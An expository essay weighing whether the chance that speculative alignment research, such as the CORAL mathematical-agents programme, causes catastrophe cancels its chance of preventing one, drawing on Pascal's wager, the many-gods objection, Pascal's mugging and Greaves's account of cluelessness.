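# Backfire risks in speculative alignment research and the argument that they cancel its expected value

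## What it means for a tiny chance of harm to cancel a tiny chance of success

Speculative alignment research tries to make artificial intelligence (AI) systems pursue the goals their makers intend, using approaches that will probably fail but would matter greatly if they succeeded. Its supporters usually defend it by pointing to the scale of the catastrophe it might prevent, in which advanced AI kills or permanently disempowers most people. A sceptic can reply that the same research also has a small chance of causing that catastrophe, and that the two small chances may cancel out.

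The Computational Rational Agents Laboratory (CORAL) is a long shot of this kind. In *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*, Vanessa Kosoy asked donors to pay for a third researcher to join her and Alex Appel, who together had spent about $400,000 in the previous year. They are working on a mathematical theory of agents, systems that model the world and plan towards goals. According to the programme's agenda, *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), such a theory would let researchers prove that a particular AI design is aligned under stated assumptions. Suppose a company is about to build a system far more capable than any person, with a design that would make it pursue something its makers never wanted. If CORAL's theory exposes the flaw in time, and the company switches to a design with such a proof, two or three people will have averted a catastrophe. *The Learning-Theoretic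 Agenda* is fairly optimistic that the programme will lead to a solution, but much less sure that it will do so in time.

The same project could also do harm. A theory of how agents learn is useful to anyone who builds agents, and Kosoy writes that one strand of the work might yield new learning algorithms able to compete with deep learning, the method behind today's AI. A developer with no interest in the proofs could use the algorithms to build dangerous systems sooner. The proofs are also a risk, because their guarantees hold only if their assumptions do. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* compares this to computer security, where a provably secure protocol does not protect a user whose password is a birthday. A company that trusted the proof and skipped other checks might release a system it would otherwise have held back. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell,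 suggested in an October 2025 interview that excitement about one alignment technique might lead people to drop another approach that would have worked. Anthony DiGiovanni excerpts the interview in *Quotes*, a compilation of remarks on the subject.

Outcomes like these are backfires, in which research meant to lower the risk of catastrophe raises it. They are easy to overlook when assessing a project. In response to a standard question about how the project might fail, Kosoy's funding proposal lists three ways: the group finds no suitable researcher, it hires someone who turns out not to be good enough, or the research direction leads nowhere. In all three, the money is lost but the world is otherwise unchanged.

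### Alignment, capabilities and expected value

Alignment concerns what a system is trying to do. In 2026, the computer scientist Stephen Casper told Shapira, host of the podcast *Doom Debates*, that it means getting systems to do what their creators want. A system can behave well for a long time and then stop. The UK government's AI Security Institute says this can happen when the system meets inputs unlike those in its training, when someone writes a prompt designed to break it, when the reward signal in training measured the wrong thing, or when human oversight fails.

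Capabilities are what a system can do, whatever its goal. Alignment and capabilities are distinct concepts, but they are hard to separate in practice. For example, Orthogonal, another small alignment organisation, planned to write a formal goal that would lead to a good world if something pursued it, and to design an AI that takes a formal goal as input and pursues it. Writing the goal is purely alignment work, but the AI would presumably be just as effective at pursuing somebody else's goal.

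Choices with uncertain results are usually compared by expected value, which is calculated by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding the results. For example, a ticket with a 1 in 100 chance of winning $500 has an expected value of $5. Philosophers disagree about whether expected value is still a sound guide when the chances are tiny and the prizes vast, a problem known as Pascal's mugging.

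For a research project the sum is short. Let *b* be the chance that the project averts a catastrophe that would otherwise have happened, *h* the chance that it causes one that would otherwise not have happened, and *V* the value at stake in whether the catastrophe happens. In every other case the project makes no difference, either because the catastrophe comes regardless or because it was never going to come. This gives:

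net value = (*b* − *h*)*V* − cost

Both *b* and *h* are separate from the overall chance of catastrophe. Casper puts that chance at 5 to 10% and Shapira at around 50%, but Casper told Shapira that the number matters less than how much anyone's actions can change it. Similarly, in *Is Alignment Unsafe?*, Kirk-Giannini tests an alignment strategy by comparing the probability of a safe outcome if people adopt it with the probability if AI research continues without it. The difference between those probabilities is exactly *b* − *h*, which excludes anything that would have happened anyway, good or bad.

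### A worked example

Suppose *b* is 3 in a million, *h* is 2 in a million and *V* is 8 billion lives, roughly everyone now alive. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured either chance for any project. The chance of success is worth 24,000 expected lives and the chance of harm takes away 16,000, which leaves 8,000 before cost. The table keeps *b* fixed and varies *h*. It also shows the results if the stakes are ten times larger, as they would be for someone who counts some future generations.

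| *b* (per million) | *h* (per million) | Net expected lives, *V* = 8 billion | Net expected lives, *V* = 80 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 8,000 | 80,000 |
| 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 4 | −8,000 | −80,000 |

Larger stakes increase the size of the expected value but don't change its sign. An advocate therefore can't answer the worry about backfire by stressing how much is at stake, because the same *V* multiplies both the harm and the benefit.

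It is often easier to think about how likely a project is to matter at all, and then about which way. Write *m* for the chance that it makes a difference in either direction (*b* + *h*), and *s* for the share of that chance that is good (*b*/*m*). Then *b* is *ms*, *h* is *m*(1 − *s*), and the formula becomes:

net value = *m*(2*s* − 1)*V* − cost

In the base example, *m* is 5 in a million and *s* is 60%, so 2*s* − 1 is 0.2 and the net shift is again 1 in a million. Before cost, the result is positive only if *s* is above one half. The size of *m*, which people tend to argue about, affects only how large the result is.

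Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that compares charitable causes, used a similar structure in its 2023 cross-cause cost-effectiveness model. In each simulated run, a project against extinction may do nothing, save humanity, or cause an extinction that would not otherwise have occurred. The placeholder values for a very large project on AI misalignment were a 97.3% chance of no effect and a 70% chance that any effect would be good rather than bad. So *s* is 70% and *m* is 2.7%, which is thousands of times larger than any *m* in the CORAL range.

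Even so, when the model allowed for a long future, the average over 150,000 simulated runs swung between positive and negative, and it settled only with billions of runs. It swung because the outcomes that counted were rare and enormous. Rethink Priorities adds that these swings do not make the expected value unknowable. They do suggest that nobody could learn whether a long shot's expected value is positive or negative by watching how a handful of long shots turn out.

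### When the good and bad outcomes differ in size

Using a single *V* assumes that the catastrophe a project might cause is as bad as the one it might avert. If they differ, the net value is *bV*₁ − *hV*₂ − cost, where *V*₁ is what success would save and *V*₂ is what a backfire would lose. *Could AI alignment research be bad?*, a question-and-answer page, describes a case where the backfire could be worse. A "near miss" is a system aligned with something close to human values but lacking a critical element, and it might produce suffering on a scale that is arguably worse than extinction. In the base example, a backfire one and a half times as bad as the catastrophe averted would be enough to cancel the expected benefit, because 2 in a million of 12 billion is 24,000, the same as 3 in a million of 8 billion. If the backfire were milder than the catastrophe averted, the net value would be higher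 than the single-*V* calculation gives.

The rule that stakes never change the sign of the expected value holds only where the size of the stakes is unrelated to the direction of the effect. Rethink Priorities warns that its model draws each uncertain quantity independently, and that if projects were more likely to backfire in the futures where humanity would have spread fastest through space, their expected value might be massively negative. In a simple example, there are two equally likely futures. In the first, 8 billion lives are at stake, and the chances are 3 in a million for good and 2 in a million for harm. In the second, 80 billion lives are at stake and the chances are reversed. Averaged over both futures, the chance of good, *b*, equals the chance of harm, *h*, so a calculation using only averages would give a net value of zero. The correct figure is half of 8,000 minus half of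 80,000, or a loss of 36,000 expected lives.

### Equal, nearly equal, or unknown

People who say that the chances "cancel" may mean any of three claims, and these have different consequences.

In strict cancellation, *b* equals *h* exactly, so the project's expected value is minus its cost, however large *V* is. A claim of strict cancellation needs a reason, since two chances that depend on different chains of events would be equal only by coincidence or because the evidence supports them equally.

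The claim that *b* is close to *h* is much easier to believe than the claim that they are equal, but it proves much less. Karnofsky, quoted at the start of Elias Schmied's *A brief list of ways AI safety efforts could be net negative* (2026), guesses that as people learn of more considerations, the odds that their work does good will look less like 51 to 49 and more like "50+ε%", or barely above even. He was talking about AI safety work in general, which he still thinks is a great cause. If *s* is 51% in the base example and *m* stays at 5 in a million, the net is 800 expected lives, a tenth of the original figure. With stakes this large, near-equality removes the reason to act only if the gap between *h* and *b* is so small that the expected benefit no longer justifies the cost of the work.

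The remaining claim is that nobody can tell which of the two is larger. DiGiovanni doubts that anyone can weigh the backfire effects against the benefits precisely enough to call a project positive or negative in expectation without making an arbitrary judgment, and he asks whether the estimates allow for effects no one has discovered yet. If someone knows only that *h* is between 1 and 5 in a million, and *b* is 3 in a million, the formula gives a net value anywhere from minus 16,000 to plus 16,000 lives. She could report the midpoint, zero, but that would assume the two chances are equal, which she doesn't know.

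A percentage in this debate may refer to any of these. Schmied puts the chance that AI safety work has been net positive so far at maybe 60%, a view he says he holds very loosely. That figure is his confidence about a whole field's net effect, while the 60% in the base example is the share of one project's possible effects that are good. His 60% is compatible with an expected value that is large, small or negative, depending on how good the good case is and how bad the bad one is.

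### Harm and wasted money

Once cost is included, research can have negative net value even if it doesn't make catastrophe more likely. Suppose that CORAL's budget would have saved 100 lives if donors had given it to a health charity (the figure is again invented). If *b* equals *h*, the net value is minus 100, only because the donors could have done more good elsewhere. If *h* is 4 in a million, the net value is minus 8,100, and all but 100 of that is expected harm from the research itself, which would remain even if the research were free. Donors then have reason not only to give elsewhere but to want the work stopped, whoever pays for it.

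Larger stakes can make the project better than the charity only if *b* exceeds *h*. If the difference is 1 in a hundred million, the project saves 80 lives in expectation when 8 billion are at stake, which is fewer than the charity would have saved, but it saves 800 and overtakes the charity when 80 billion are at stake.

A project may also make no difference because someone else would have done the same work. *Assessing the impact of safety work needs equilibrium*, a forum essay of September 2026, argues this about safety research that AI companies already have commercial reasons to do. Outside money mostly replaces what the companies would have spent, so the long-run effect may be "neutral in expectation". Replacement shrinks *m*, which lowers the chances of success and harm together rather than making one cancel the other. The essay exempts alignment moonshots, which is fair for a project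 like CORAL, since no company is likely to fund it as a by-product of selling software.

One common estimate of *b* divides the chance that the whole field averts a catastrophe by the number of people working in it. Even without replacement, this average is too high. A commenter on *Expected ethical value of a career in AI safety* points out that 500 researchers would probably have much more than half the chance of 1,000, so one more person adds less than the average. The same may well be true of *h*, in which case *m* falls while *s* stays roughly the same.

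Standard methods of choosing among causes don't obviously account for the chance that a project backfires. One familiar method multiplies scores for a problem's scale, neglectedness and solvability. *Assessment of AI safety agendas* proposes adding a factor for uncertainty about whether the impact is good or bad. This is sensible because the three original scores are never negative, so their product can't show that a project does harm.

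### Four positions and three routes to harm

Some argue that the chances do cancel, much as critics of Pascal's wager reply that another god might punish believers in Pascal's. DiGiovanni holds that there are real reasons on both sides and no way of weighing them that settles whether the research helps or harms on balance. Others hold that it helps on balance, and Kirk-Giannini supports their case by disputing the philosopher Inchul Yum's claim that alignment does net harm because aligned systems are easier for malicious people to use. Casper thinks the research harms on balance, and told Shapira he was fairly sure he would press a button that halted research on aligning systems smarter than humans.

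Much of the disagreement about *h* concerns three possible effects of alignment research. It may make AI systems more capable, or bring capable ones sooner, leaving less time to make them safe. It may create false assurance, giving a company or government more confidence in a system than its safety warrants and leading it to allow a release it would otherwise have stopped. It may also hasten whole brain emulation, which means running a working copy of a particular brain on a computer. Emulation could be a safer path to advanced AI or a new source of danger.

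## The many-gods objection and the case that long shots cancel

The debate over whether remote chances cancel is much older than worries about AI. The seventeenth-century French mathematician Blaise Pascal held that a person who can't tell whether God exists should try to believe anyway, because belief might bring an infinite reward. Critics replied that other gods are possible, and that some of them might reward the opposite choice. A sceptic who says an alignment project is as likely to cause a catastrophe as to prevent one is making much the same reply. Philosophers have tested this reply thoroughly in the case of gods, so that case is useful for seeing when it works.

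### Pascal's wager as a decision table

Pascal set out the wager in a note in his *Pensées*, which contains three arguments according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pascal’s Wager*. Most of the later literature concerns the third, which is meant to work however unlikely it is that God exists. In *The Many Gods Objection to Pascal’s Wager*, Craig Duncan (2018) puts this argument in a decision table, with a person's choices as rows and the possible states of the world as columns. In his version, God gives eternal life to believers and lets everyone else cease to exist at death. Let *p* be the probability that this God exists.

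| Choice | God exists (*p*) | No god exists (1 − *p*) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Believe | infinite | finite | infinite |
| Don't believe | finite | finite | finite |

Infinity multiplied by any positive number is still infinity, so believing comes out infinitely better whether *p* is one in two or one in a trillion. Pascal offers people whom the evidence leaves undecided a practical reason to believe, without claiming to have shown that God exists.

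The Enlightenment philosopher Denis Diderot remarked that an imam could argue the same way. If a second god might exist who rewards only Muslims, Islam has infinite expected value too, and the table gives no reason to prefer Christianity to Islam or the reverse. It still favors both over unbelief, which has only finite expected value. Some defenders of the wager settle for the weaker conclusion that one should believe in some god or other.

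A critic of Pascal's wager can add a god who rewards only unbelievers. In the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pascal's Wager about God*, Paul Saka describes such a deity, the Professor's God, who rewards people for staying sceptical when evidence is lacking and punishes those who took up belief out of self-interest. The critic can also make the argument without a god. Gregory Mougin and Elliott Sober (1994), in *Betting against Pascal's Wager*, suggested that undiscovered laws of nature might give atheists eternal pleasure after death and theists eternal pain. Let *q* be the probability of a god who rewards only unbelievers.

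| Choice | A god rewards believers (*p*) | A god rewards unbelievers (*q*) | Neither exists | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Believe | infinite | finite | finite | infinite |
| Don't believe | finite | infinite | finite | infinite |

Both choices now have infinite expected value, so belief has lost its advantage. The critic only has to give the new god a probability *q* above zero, and philosophers commonly reserve zero for contradictions. How far above zero doesn't matter, for the same reason that the size of *p* didn't matter in Pascal's argument.

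### Infinite and finite stakes

Duncan calls this the ambitious version of the objection because it is meant to defeat the wager for any *q* above zero. He thinks it fails, and illustrates why with two free lottery tickets. Each ticket's outcome depends on a marble drawn from an urn that holds 999,999 black marbles and one white one. One ticket pays a million dollars if the marble is black, and the other pays the same if it is white. Anyone would take the ticket that wins on black. If the prize were a trillion units of happiness, the choice would be even clearer. But if the prize is infinite, both tickets have infinite expected value, and the calculation gives no reason to prefer either. Since the ticket that wins on black is plainly still better, the calculation must be at fault.

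Amanda Askell (2012), in *Common objections to Pascal’s wager*, makes the same point with two doors at the gates of heaven. One leads straight in, while the other gives a one in a billion chance of getting in and otherwise leads to annihilation. Anyone who even slightly prefers the first door has accepted that probabilities still matter when the rewards are infinite.

Infinite rewards cause problems beyond the choice of a god. Anthony Duff and Alan Hájek pointed out that tossing a coin and believing only if it lands heads also has infinite expected value, because half of infinity is infinity. Jackson and Rogers (2019) note in *Salvaging Pascal's Wager* that even tying a shoe has infinite expected value, since the person tying it might come to believe later. Anyone who wants to use infinite values therefore needs an extra rule for choosing among options that all have infinite expected value.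 George Schlesinger and Jeff Jordan, who defend the wager, proposed choosing the one most likely to deliver the infinite reward.

Jackson and Rogers prefer a method that also accounts for how good each reward is. They assume that any heaven or hell provides a finite amount of happiness or suffering per day, weight that amount by how likely the person thinks the religion is, and look at the ratio the totals approach as the number of days grows. In their example, a man named Peter gives atheism a 50% probability and Islam 3%. Atheism ranks well ahead over the first 100 years, but Islam ranks first in the limit. This is because finite lifetimes become negligible compared with endless ones, and because the version of Islam in the example has a harsher hell than the two other endless-afterlife religions that Peter finds equally likely. An afterlife that rewards atheists can be added to the comparison,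 but it would rank first only if Peter thought it probable enough. Jackson and Rogers expect that for most people some other religion would rank higher.

Finite stakes need no special rule. Duncan replaces infinity with *H*, a finite number so large that any gain or loss in this life is negligible beside it. The comparison then becomes:

value of believing − value of not believing = (*p* − *q*)*H* − *c*

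Here *c* is whatever a person gives up in this life by believing. If *p* is 2 in 100,000 and *q* is 1 in 100,000, believing has a higher expected value than not believing by about a hundred-thousandth of *H*, which is still enormous. If the two probabilities are swapped, not believing has the higher expected value by about the same amount. Duncan concludes that belief is the better bet, for all practical purposes, if and only if *p* is greater than *q*.

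This is the formula for a research project, (*b* − *h*)*V* − cost, with different letters. The project is worth funding if *b* − *h* is greater than the cost divided by *V*. If CORAL's budget could have saved 100 lives elsewhere and 8 billion lives are at stake, *b* − *h* must be greater than 1.25 in 100 million. A sceptic who points out only that *h* is above zero hasn't shown whether the project meets that threshold. The ambitious objection doesn't apply where *V* is finite, because it relied on infinite value to make every positive probability as good as every other.

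### Looking for a reason to favour one god

If probabilities decide the matter, a defender of the wager needs some reason to think *p* is greater than *q*. Countless theories fit any set of observations, and scientists usually prefer the simpler ones. William Lycan and Schlesinger hoped the same preference would pick out one god from the many. Armour-Garb (1999), in *Betting on God*, argues that simplicity won't single one out, although he thinks the many-gods problem has another solution.

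Schlesinger also appealed to the principle of sufficient reason, roughly the idea that everything has an explanation. Saka makes a related complaint that people who accept the principle in a form that leads to a particular god are likely to be believers already, so they have no use for the wager, while everyone else will deny that it makes that god more probable. He thinks the appeal to simplicity meets a similar challenge. It may help against more elaborate invented gods, such as one mentioned in Pasternack (2012), *The Many Gods Objection to Pascal's Wager* (an earlier article with the same title as Duncan's), who rewards only those who prefer Chardonnay to all other wines. But a god who rewards unbelief, the kind that threatens the wager, is hardly more complicated than one who rewards belief.

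Jordan tried to exclude such gods by appealing to tradition, arguing that we may ignore any god that no living religion backs, just as someone tossing a coin reasonably ignores the chance that it will land on its edge. Many generations have examined the traditional gods, whereas philosophers made up the others to win an argument. Pasternack doubts that this long examination is worth much, since the same tradition also held that demons spread disease. Thomas Aquinas may have been as clever as Isaac Newton, but he didn't know Newton's laws of motion, which undercut one of Aquinas's proofs of God.

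Saka raises three further objections to the restriction. Its supporters want to consider only "genuine options" but never define the term clearly, and in practice a god who isn't a genuine option is hard to tell from one who merely strikes the speaker as bizarre. Dismissing improbable gods is also odd in an argument that asks unbelievers to take an improbable God seriously because so much is at stake. The restriction also wouldn't save Pascal's argument, since some traditional religions don't reward belief in God. Saka gives the example of an atheistic form of Buddhism in which people attain nirvana by clearing their minds, which belief in God helps to fill. A later defence, *Pascal, Pascalberg, and friends* (2020), agrees that earlier writers failed to justify ignoring exotic religions, but argues that some people are blameless, or even praiseworthy, if they consider only one religion.

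A similar restriction, to effects that have a track record, would exclude CORAL's benefit as well as its harm. Nobody has ever seen a mathematical theory of agents cause an AI catastrophe or prevent one, so someone defending CORAL couldn't use the restriction to dismiss only the harm.

Askell asks what evidence there is for the god who shuns believers. God, if there is one, has stayed hidden and has made people able to proportion their beliefs to evidence, as one might expect of a god who dislikes unsupported faith. But God has also made people able to calculate expected values, and a great deal of historical testimony supports gods who want belief. Askell suspects that the evidence against the god who shuns believers is stronger. The point about expected values seems weak, since a god of either kind might create people who can calculate them, so her case depends mainly on the testimony.

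Duncan puts less trust in the testimony. He notes that the Gospel writers were not eyewitnesses and wrote decades after the events, that their accounts are inconsistent in places, and that other religions have scriptures and miracles of their own. He allows that the New Testament may still be weak evidence for a God who saves only Christians, but he sets a moral argument against it. He argues that it would be unjust for any god to deny people salvation because of an innocent belief. But the wager is for people who lack sufficient evidence, and a god who rewards their unbelief is at least rewarding them for respecting the evidence. That makes him somewhat less unjust than a god who rewards faith without sufficient evidence. Since a perfect God would not be unjust, Duncan concludes that the god who favours sceptics is slightly more plausible.

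This leads to what Duncan calls the modest version of the objection. It holds that the wager's God and the god who favours sceptics are both extremely improbable, that some evidence favours each, and that nobody can estimate probabilities precisely enough to know which is likelier. Unlike the ambitious version, the modest one needs an argument about evidence.

Duncan's argument relies partly on both probabilities being small, and that part is less convincing. A person with two tickets in a lottery of a hundred million is clearly twice as likely to win as a person with one. The gods are hard to compare because scripture and morality are such different kinds of evidence, and the same will be true of *b* and *h*. The fact that both are a few in a million is no reason to think they are equal, or even hard to rank.

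Duncan also discusses a case with no evidence on either side, in which the possible gods are morally flawed. His moral argument then no longer favours the god who rewards sceptics, because a flawed god might well be unjust. Scripture no longer favours the god who rewards Christians either, because the New Testament does not describe a flawed god. He therefore sees no reason to think one flawed god likelier than the other. Askell doubts that belief and unbelief could ever be exactly as likely to earn the reward, and asks what the evidence for such symmetry could be. Duncan's case suggests that two possibilities can be on a par because there is no evidence about either of them.

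### Pascal's mugging and the many muggers

In Pascal's mugging, a stranger offers a vast but finite reward instead of the infinite one in Pascal's wager. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, introduced the problem in a 2007 blog post about a stranger who claims powers from outside "the Matrix", and the philosopher Nick Bostrom retold it as a dialogue in 2009. In Bostrom's version, an unarmed mugger asks Pascal for his wallet, which holds 10 livres, and promises to return the next day with more. Pascal puts the chance that the mugger will keep his word at one in 1,000, so the mugger offers 2,000 times the value of the wallet, which makes the offer worth 20 livres in expectation, twice what Pascal would give up. Eventually the mugger claims to have magical powers and offers 1,000 quadrillion days of bliss. If Pascal gives him a one in 10 quadrillion chance of delivering them, handing over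 the wallet is worth 100 days of bliss in expectation.

*How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger* (Hiller and Hasan, 2023) continues the dialogue. Pascal first tries lowering the probability as the promise grows. He gives a promise of *x* days a probability of 1/(1,000,000 × (*x* + 1,000)), so no promise is worth even a millionth of a day. The mugger replies that, for any promise of *x* days, his boss has arranged for 2^*x* colleagues to silently make the same promise. When Pascal adds up the expected value of all the promises he might receive, the total grows without limit, even if he divides it by 1,000 quadrillion because the story sounds absurd. He could choose a formula that lowers the probability faster, but his only reason would be to keep his wallet, and he might need another formula after the mugger's next claim. He could refuse to assign probabilities to such promises,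 but then he would have to explain why he assigns them to anything else.

In Hiller and Hasan's own answer, a stranger who has been listening in the alley points out that an expected-value comparison has to include what might happen if Pascal refuses as well as if he pays. The mugger has talked only about paying. But another figure in the alley might give Pascal 1,000 quadrillion days of bliss precisely because he refused. The mugger calls this outlandish, yet he can't dismiss it, because he has already insisted that nothing possible has a probability of zero. Pascal sees no reason to think it less likely than the mugger's own promise.

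The stranger says that Pascal's choice can change how likely a remote outcome is. The wallet is more likely to grow wings and land in the mugger's sink if the mugger takes it home than if Pascal keeps it. But if Pascal keeps it, there is a matching chance that it will land in his own sink. So each remote outcome of paying has a partner among the remote outcomes of refusing, with the same probability and value. Pascal can drop both sets from the calculation, which leaves only the 10 livres that paying would cost him. Hiller and Hasan call this the "many muggers" response, after the many-gods objection.

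Hiller and Hasan insist that Pascal may ignore these outcomes because they come in pairs that cancel, and that improbability alone is not enough. For example, a single car journey has a slight chance of worsening the effects of climate change and a slight chance of easing them. Harm is more likely, so the two chances do not cancel, and the driver should count the difference. Hiller and Hasan make a similar point about the danger that the mugger will knock Pascal out. The chance of a blow in any particular quadrillionth of a second is minute, but stepping back lowers every one of those chances, so Pascal has good reason to do it.

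The pairing also has to hold on Pascal's own evidence. The stranger admits that some outcomes may be objectively likelier than their partners. He claims only that Pascal has no reason to give either set as a whole a greater expected value, and he concedes that Pascal might have to pay if he had such a reason. With a reward this large, almost any reason would be enough. If the probability of receiving the 1,000 quadrillion days were only 1 in 10 quadrillion higher from paying than from refusing, the difference would again be worth 100 days of bliss. Yudkowsky had considered this kind of solution in 2007 and denied that it resolved the problem, though he had no satisfactory solution of his own.

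The mugger thinks that Pascal does have such a reason, because he has given his word and the silent figures in the alley have not. Hiller and Hasan reply with Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising probabilities given new evidence. Someone who could hand out quadrillions of days of bliss would be much less likely than an ordinary thief to ask for a wallet, so the request is evidence that the mugger has no such powers. They add that Bostrom and Yudkowsky were wrong to suggest that the mugger's word should make his claim more credible. Their argument is a good reason to give the promise very little credence, but it doesn't establish that the reward for refusing is exactly as probable. For that, Hiller and Hasan still rely on the judgment that Pascal has no evidence that makes one more probable than the other.

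Hiller and Hasan also briefly consider the long-term future. In 2021 the philosopher Dylan Balfour argued that reasoning like the mugger's would require us to devote every decision, however trivial, to the wellbeing of future people. Hiller and Hasan say their response defeats Balfour's argument only where the tiny risks to future people have symmetrical partners. They believe some of the risks he discusses do, but they leave the reasons for another occasion.

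### The case for cancellation in alignment research

A sceptic about speculative alignment research can use this reasoning. A donor who reads about CORAL thinks of a world in which its theory exposes a fatal flaw in time, because the project's supporters describe that outcome. Like the mugger, they have drawn attention to the remote outcomes on one side, and the failures listed in Kosoy's funding proposal would waste only money. But the donor can easily find opposite outcomes. A company might trust the proofs too much, a careless developer might use the algorithms, or the researcher whom the donation pays for might learn a great deal about agents and then leave to build them. With a little thought, the donor can match every way the project could save the world with a way it could destroy it.

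The donor also has very little evidence for ranking these stories. Nobody has built an advanced AI system on CORAL's theory, so there is no record of how such systems behave. A trial can catch a drug that harms patients because it has many patients and a comparison group, but a catastrophe that kills most people happens at most once, so experience won't settle the matter either. Until then, a harmful project may look just like a helpful one, since both publish theorems and hire mathematicians. The sceptic concludes that the donor is in Pascal's position, able to imagine rewards and penalties on both sides but unable to say which are likelier. If she gives the two sides equal probability, the remote outcomes cancel and only the cost of the grant remains. She is then applying the principle of indifference, which the philosopher Hilary Greaves accepts for some decisions of this kind and rejects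 for others.

This is surely right for some of the grant's effects. Hiring a mathematician changes who takes which flat and who sits next to whom on a train, and one of those changes might eventually cause or prevent a catastrophe. The donor has no evidence connecting a particular seat on a train with either result. These effects are like the winged wallet, and she can ignore them for the reason Hiller and Hasan give.

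The outcomes people argue about are different, because they have ordinary causes that the donor knows something about. She has some idea of how often companies adopt academic methods, how quickly published algorithms spread, and whether engineers skip tests when they think they have a proof. In this respect, CORAL's effects are more like those of the car journey than those of the mugger's magic. Hiller and Hasan distinguish their driving and knock-out cases from scenarios that "grandly violate what we take to be the causal order of things", and they argue for cancellation only in scenarios of that kind.

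Finding a harmful story to match each helpful one doesn't show that the two are equally probable. A smoke alarm might save a family, and it might also kill someone who falls off a ladder while changing the battery. A critic could keep pairing lives saved with lives lost indefinitely, but nobody would infer that smoke alarms save no lives on balance. If any imaginable harm were enough to cancel a benefit, there would be no case for any precaution. Jackson and Rogers answer a similar worry about endlessly many possible gods by pointing out that every decision has endlessly many possible outcomes, and that decision theory would be useless if a person had to list them all.

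The probability of each story depends on its own series of steps. The figures below are invented, chosen to match the totals in the base example: 3 in a million for *b* and 2 in a million for *h*.

| Route | The research produces | Someone uses it | It decides the outcome | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help | A usable theory in time: 1 in 100 | A company changes its design: 3 in 100 | The old design would have been fatal: 1 in 100 | 3 in a million |
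| Harm | Competitive learning algorithms: 1 in 1,000 | A careless developer adopts them: 1 in 2 | The lost time proves fatal: 1 in 250 | 2 in a million |

None of the three steps towards harm is the opposite of a step towards help, so there is no reason to expect the two products to match. The donor can also learn about one route without learning about the other. Suppose she finds out that the group keeps its algorithms private, which cuts the chance of a careless developer adopting them to 1 in 10. Then *h* falls to 0.4 in a million and *b* does not change. Or suppose she learns that companies almost never abandon a profitable design, and lowers the chance that a company will change course to 1 in 100. Then *b* falls to 1 in a million and the project does harm in expectation. Strict cancellation would require the two products to stay equal after such evidence, and the many-muggers argument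 gives no reason to expect that.

The comparison with the mugger also fails on the request for money. His request counts against him because a man with his supposed powers would not need a wallet. A research group needs a salary for its third member whether its approach is sound or hopeless, so the donor learns very little from the request. She can also read the mathematics, ask other researchers whether the assumptions are realistic, and find out what the group does with its dangerous results. Pascal had no comparable way to check the mugger's story.

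A sceptic may answer that these checks don't help her much and that every number in the table is a guess. This is reasonable, but it supports a version of Duncan's modest objection, that nobody can say whether *b* or *h* is larger, rather than the claim that they are equal.

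## When evidence conflicts and the sign cannot be settled

Duncan's modest objection leaves a donor with some reasons to expect help from CORAL, some reasons to expect harm, and no obvious way to compare them. Philosophers call this kind of predicament cluelessness. Greaves (2016), in *Cluelessness*, distinguishes two forms. In simple cluelessness, a person knows nothing that connects her act with its remote effects, so she can leave those effects out of the expected-value calculation. In complex cluelessness, she knows several things that point in opposite directions, and the calculation may have no answer. A sceptic who says the chances of help and harm cancel must assume that alignment research is a case of simple cluelessness.

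### Actual effects and expected effects

Suppose someone walking home stops to help an old lady across the road. This slightly changes the timing of the rest of both their journeys, so they delay or hurry the strangers they meet. Some of those strangers will conceive a child that day, and a delay of a few seconds is enough to change which sperm fertilises the egg. A different child is then born, who lives a different life and has different descendants. The remote consequences of helping are therefore likely to matter far more than the help itself.

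The philosophers G. E. Moore and J. J. C. Smart suggested that such effects fade with time, like ripples on a pond. Greaves replies that they grow, since the number of altered lives increases with each generation. She also uses the mathematics of random walks to reject the idea that the good and bad effects roughly cancel out. Suppose each remote effect is a step *Z* that is worth +1 or −1 with equal probability, independently of the others. After *n* steps the total is *S*ₙ = *Z*₁ + … + *Z*ₙ. Many of the steps offset one another, but the total's average distance from zero still grows in proportion to the square root of *n*, from about 8 after 100 steps to about 80 after 10,000. Nobody can therefore be much more than 50% confident that helping the old lady will turn out better than walking past.

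Expected effects, however, can cancel. Helping her might lead to a murderous dictator in the twenty-second century, but so might walking past. If each choice has probability *r* of leading to a dictator who does harm *D*, the difference in expected value is −*rD* + *rD*, which is zero however large *D* is. The many-muggers response pairs possibilities in the same way. A random walk shows how both results can hold at once, because its average distance from the start keeps growing while its average position stays at zero.

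Greaves concludes that a decision can rest on foreseeable effects alone, but she defines "foreseeable" broadly. An effect counts if the choice shifts its probability in a definite direction, even if it remains extremely unlikely either way. A donor therefore can't ignore CORAL's few-in-a-million chance of averting a catastrophe merely because it is small.

### Lenman's objection to indifference

In 2000 the philosopher James Lenman objected that this reasoning depends on the principle of indifference, which he thinks is false. The principle requires a person to give two possibilities equal probability when she has no more reason to believe one than the other, a relation philosophers call evidential symmetry. For example, someone who knows only that a coin is about to land heads or tails should give each a probability of one half. Greaves accepts that she needs some version of the principle.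 Without one, she couldn't criticise a person who was 90% sure, for no reason, that the dictator would follow from helping rather than from walking past.

The principle of indifference gives different answers depending on how you divide up the possibilities, which is called the problem of multiple partitions. Suppose someone is about to take a book from a shelf, and you know only that each cover has a single colour. Red gets a probability of one half if the possibilities are "red" and "not red", but a smaller probability if they are red, blue, yellow and so on. Continuous quantities cause a similar problem. If a square tile has a side between 0 and 2 centimetres, indifference about length gives a probability of one half that the side is below 1 centimetre, while indifference about area, which lies between 0 and 4 square centimetres, gives one quarter.

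Many philosophers have abandoned the principle for this reason. Greaves thinks they go too far, because the paradox refutes only the unrestricted version. To interpret a trial, medical researchers need some view of how likely each result was beforehand, and they commonly start from a "flat" prior, which applies the same principle. Greaves admits that she can't say exactly which restricted version is true, but she thinks the principle clearly applies to the case of the old lady, since every story about helping has a precise and equally plausible counterpart about not helping.

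This seems right, and the counterparts also avoid the problem that the book raises. The two dictator stories differ only in which act comes first. Any division of one into finer possibilities applies equally to the other, so they still receive equal shares.

### Complex cluelessness

Greaves gives three conditions for complex cluelessness about a pair of acts:

- There are some reasons to think that the unforeseeable consequences of one act would tend to be substantially better than those of the other.
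- There are also some reasons to think that they would tend to be substantially worse.
- It is unclear how to weigh these reasons against each other.

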